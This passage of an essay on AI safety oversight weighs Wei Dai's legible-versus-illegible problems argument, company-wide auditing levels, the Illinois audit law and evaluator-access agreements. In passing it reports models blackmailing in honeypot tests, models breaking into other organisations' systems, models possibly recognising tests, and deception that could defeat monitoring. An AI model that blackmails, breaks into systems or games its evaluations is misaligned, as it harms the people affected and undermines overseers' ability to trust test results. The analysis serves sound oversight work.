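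In the effort model, unwatched work is neglected because it competes with watched work for effort. Here, training on the advice conversations improved the honeypot score with far less data than training on scenarios similar to the honeypots, and it also improved the held-out result. Even a team that cared only about the blackmail rate would have had good reason to train on the advice conversations, if it had known how well they worked.

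The two goals did not compete for training data in this case, so the researchers' limited knowledge of which training would carry over better explains the narrow fix. But the amount of data does not measure the staff hours each approach took, and designing the advice conversations may have required much more thought than generating scenarios that resembled the test.

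## Should outsiders press AI developers on single safety measures?

In a November 2025 forum post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argued that fixing a visible safety problem can make a catastrophe more likely, even if the developer takes no effort away from its other safety work. Dai was addressing researchers who choose what to work on, but the same reasoning applies to campaigners, journalists and officials who choose what to demand from developers.

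### How fixing a visible problem might do harm

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument has four steps:

1. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved.
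2. They may well release a system with illegible problems, because they don't know about those problems or don't grasp them.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and brings the release date forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, some of which could threaten humanity's survival.

Dai concludes that work on problems decision-makers readily understand does little to reduce such threats and may increase them. Dai also argues that explaining a poorly understood problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, because they would then hold back the release until someone solved it.

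Dai said the problems legible to most companies include a model that expresses a wish to wipe out humanity or helps terrorists build biological weapons. He left examples of illegible problems out of the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss them. In the discussion, he pointed to unsolved philosophical questions about AI alignment. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Readers can't easily use Dai's argument to tell an illegible problem from an unimportant one.

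The argument depends mostly on its first step. Suppose a company will have a commercially attractive model in 24 months, and that the legible problem will take 36 months to solve and the illegible one 40. If the company's leaders wait until the legible problem is solved, they release the model in month 36, and the public is exposed to the illegible problem for four months. If outside pressure gets the legible problem solved by month 30, they release the model then, and the exposure lasts ten months.

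But if the leaders would not have waited anyway, they release the model in month 24 whatever outsiders do. The pressure then cuts exposure to the legible problem from 12 months to six and leaves exposure to the illegible problem unchanged.

Let *p* be the probability that the leaders wait, and let a month of exposure to the illegible problem be *m* times as bad as a month of exposure to the legible one. The pressure adds an expected 6*pm* units of harm and removes 6(1 − *p*), so it does more harm than good when

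*p* > 1/(1 + *m*)

If the two problems are equally dangerous, the threshold is 50%. If the illegible problem is nine times as dangerous, the threshold falls to 10%. Dai's argument can therefore hold even if leaders aren't reliably cautious, provided that the illegible problems are much worse. It also depends on somebody using the extra time to solve them, because otherwise waiting only postpones the danger.

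### Would leaders wait?

A commenter called the first step "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because alignment problems were already obvious and no powerful decision-maker was halting development. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok model caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

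A third objection concerned the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic, which had prompted Dai's post. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of flaws in the document that describes how the model should behave. The commenter therefore argued that if Carlsmith did not join, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

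Dai answered that his argument still holds if one replaces "legible problems" with problems that are actually likely to delay a release. This keeps the logic intact but makes the argument much less widely applicable, since outsiders now have to know which problems those are. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but four leading developers had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The objection succeeds against a general warning about visible safety work, but it is much weaker for the few problems alarming enough to stop a release.

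### Can work on a problem make it easier to see?

Dai treats problems as either legible or illegible for simplicity, but acknowledges that the difference is one of degree. One commenter replied that if leaders only half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be a good way to show them what is wrong. Another cited research on breaking through models' safeguards. If attacks keep getting past the defences, the results support more cautious policy, so work on a highly legible problem could delay a release.

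Dai had anticipated a related argument from the researcher Paul Christiano about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. As Dai paraphrases him, Christiano held that researchers may have to align today's models, a legible problem, before they can learn to align far more capable ones. Dai asked in response whether some still less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

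These replies are most convincing early on, when nobody yet knows how hard a problem is. For example, Anthropic's attempt to lower its models' blackmail rate exposed a less obvious problem, that a better score may not carry over to other situations. The replies are less convincing once everyone understands a problem and only routine engineering remains. Dai goes further and argues that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful as soon as the problem becomes legible, if other illegible problems remain.

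### Who is responsible for the bad response?

The researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that people should not make an obvious improvement because others will respond to it badly. Dai replied that the same reasoning would excuse work on making AI more powerful, which also does harm only if someone releases or secures the result carelessly. Wentworth thought the two cases differed, because people who make AI more powerful are directly building something dangerous.

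Wentworth's objection shows that the harm in Dai's argument comes from the decision to release, so outsiders can try to change that decision instead of leaving a known fault in place. For example, they can announce before a test that passing it won't be enough to justify release. The objection doesn't show that leaders would listen. Dai agreed with another commenter that leaders' habit of judging by legible problems alone might be the most important illegible problem.

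Wentworth worried instead that people often make progress on legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. This would be a harmful spillover regardless of anyone's release date. Training a model on scenarios like a well-known test may be another example, if it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

### What pressure on one measure can achieve

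A single measure is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy, and anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test on it. It is also harder for a company to give a general assurance when asked how often its model commits blackmail in a test than when asked about safety in general.

Pressure on a single measure seems to have sped up English ambulances, despite some falsified records, and to have improved crash protection for car passengers. It can also force a first investment that makes later ones cheaper. Suppose a developer has no team for testing dangerous capabilities. Its first test, on biological weapons, costs $3 million, of which $2 million pays for secure facilities and general tools. A second test, on hacking, can share these, so it costs $1 million instead of $3 million. The two tests are then complements, because pressure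 for the first makes the second cheaper. The saving disappears if both tests need the same few specialists, who are already fully occupied.

The case for pressing a developer on a single safety measure is strongest when the developer does little safety work, because there is little other work to displace. If a developer already runs broad checks, more safety work could be lost if its staff drop those checks to improve one score.

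### What a single measure can miss about a company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the case for judging the whole company. By "frontier" AI they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They warn of abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. One cause is that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", which is close to Dai's concern. They describe four ways this can happen:

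- **Looking at the best-behaved system.** The public product may be well controlled while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker safeguards.
- **Changes after the test.** The company may switch on a new tool or relax a filter, so the system that people use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
- **Safe parts that combine badly.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still cause harm when software links many of its actions together.
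- **Security in the wrong place.** A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without any of the public safeguards.

Suppose a company runs 20 systems and one of them lacks proper safeguards. An auditor who always examines the flagship product will never find the fault if it is in another system. An auditor who picks five systems at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and the company can't know in advance which five to prepare. If two systems are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is about 45%.

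Judging a whole company requires much more discretion. A regulator can show that a company missed a numerical limit but would struggle to prove that its safety culture is poor. When Illinois legislators debated compulsory audits in 2026, the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A company may also look for a lenient auditor, and vague criteria make one easier to find.

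Outsiders could insist on a minimum result for one serious danger and still ask auditors to look for faults elsewhere. This would partly answer Dai, because solving the visible problem would no longer remove all opposition to release.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Under the proposal, outside experts would use information that isn't public to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Their review would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

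Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Main features | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
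| AAL-2 | Months of work with internal documents, staff interviews and computing records | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including hardware verification and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

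They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

They identify two dangers to the quality of audits: Goodhart's law, and standards that take years to change while AI changes within months. For both, they recommend keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods vary. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of checking the company's preferred ones, and could widen an investigation if they found something unexpected. An oversight body would inspect the auditors, and a second auditor might repeat some of their work.

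Some of these safeguards conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and criteria for success in advance, so that they can't adjust the criteria to fit the results. But a company that sees these in advance knows what to prepare for. The auditor could avoid this by filing them with the oversight body and showing them to the company only after the tests.

The assurance level could also become a scrutinised indicator. A company might advertise an AAL-2 audit that covered only its safest products, so readers need the statement of scope and exclusions that the proposal requires. The proposal borrows from finance, aviation and other industries, and nobody has yet shown that it makes AI developers safer. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from it.

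### Tests that the developer has not seen

Held-out tests are meant to keep the benefits of a clear score while making it harder to raise the score without improving what it measures. Keeping them secret takes some effort, because a tester usually has to send the questions through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions or the model's answers without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also add canary data, distinctive material that helps them detect whether a model was trained on the test.

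An auditor could pair a public test with a private one of similar difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 200 public scenarios and 24 of 200 private ones. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the public score probably overstates the improvement. With only 20 scenarios in each test, similar rates would produce about zero and two failures, and the auditor could conclude very little from that difference.

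Keeping the questions secret removes part of the single measure's appeal, because outsiders can no longer rerun the test and have to trust whoever holds it. Changing the questions every year also makes it harder to compare results across years, though testers can reduce this problem by reusing some private questions each year. Neither approach guarantees an honest result if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

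Auditors can also keep secret how much each test counts, as in the hidden incentive schemes described earlier, but this works only if they can measure all the work that matters.

### Reporting what the developer cut

None of these tests would show whether other safety work had suffered. Outsiders could learn that only if the developer said where the staff, money and computing power for a new priority came from, and what work it had postponed. In the earlier example of the enlarged containment team, a developer reporting fully would have disclosed that ten people had left other safety work.

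The closest thing in *Frontier AI Auditing* is access, from AAL-2 upwards, to records of how the company allocates its computing power. Auditors at AAL-2 would also see records of decisions and interview staff from several departments. At higher levels, auditors would use the computing records mainly to expose undisclosed training runs, but they could also compare the share of computing power that each kind of safety research received before and after an incident.

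A company could still distort such reports by relabelling ordinary product work as safety work, much as hospitals relabelled trolleys as beds. The reports would also miss work the company never started, as when a carmaker leaves the passenger side of a car unchanged. And if outsiders treated every cut as a scandal, managers would hesitate to end projects that were no longer useful.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

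Illinois adopted the first American law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

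The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, requires an auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, and to assess the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

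This is broader than a single score, but the company still writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. The bill specifies which subjects a framework must cover but doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company could weaken a promise and then pass an audit against the weaker version. But it would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, which would make some of the silent revisions that Zhu found harder to repeat.

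The bill also covers a narrower set of risks than *Frontier AI Auditing*, limited to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its audit provisions don't require private tests or an account of what safety work a company cut to make room for a new priority.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent. The engrossed bill would let a developer comply with a designated federal law instead, if that law required audits at least as strict.

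### What companies have promised

Developers have made voluntary commitments that take effect sooner. Several signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what these outsiders can examine and publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was already its business partner, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

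OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks they plausibly meet the White House commitment, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

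METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a company-level assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined several developers' most capable internal models and how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to repeat at intervals instead of following product releases, which should make it harder for companies to prepare only the model they are about to release. Each company decided what non-public information about itself METR could disclose.

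In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

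Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its findings. Its review could produce an expert judgement on biological and chemical weapons, but it can't show what happened to the rest of Anthropic's safety work. METR has broader access and could show this if its staff can see how the safety teams' workloads and computing power changed after the incidents of 2026. The terms CNA describes cover access and publication but don't commit Anthropic to reporting such changes.
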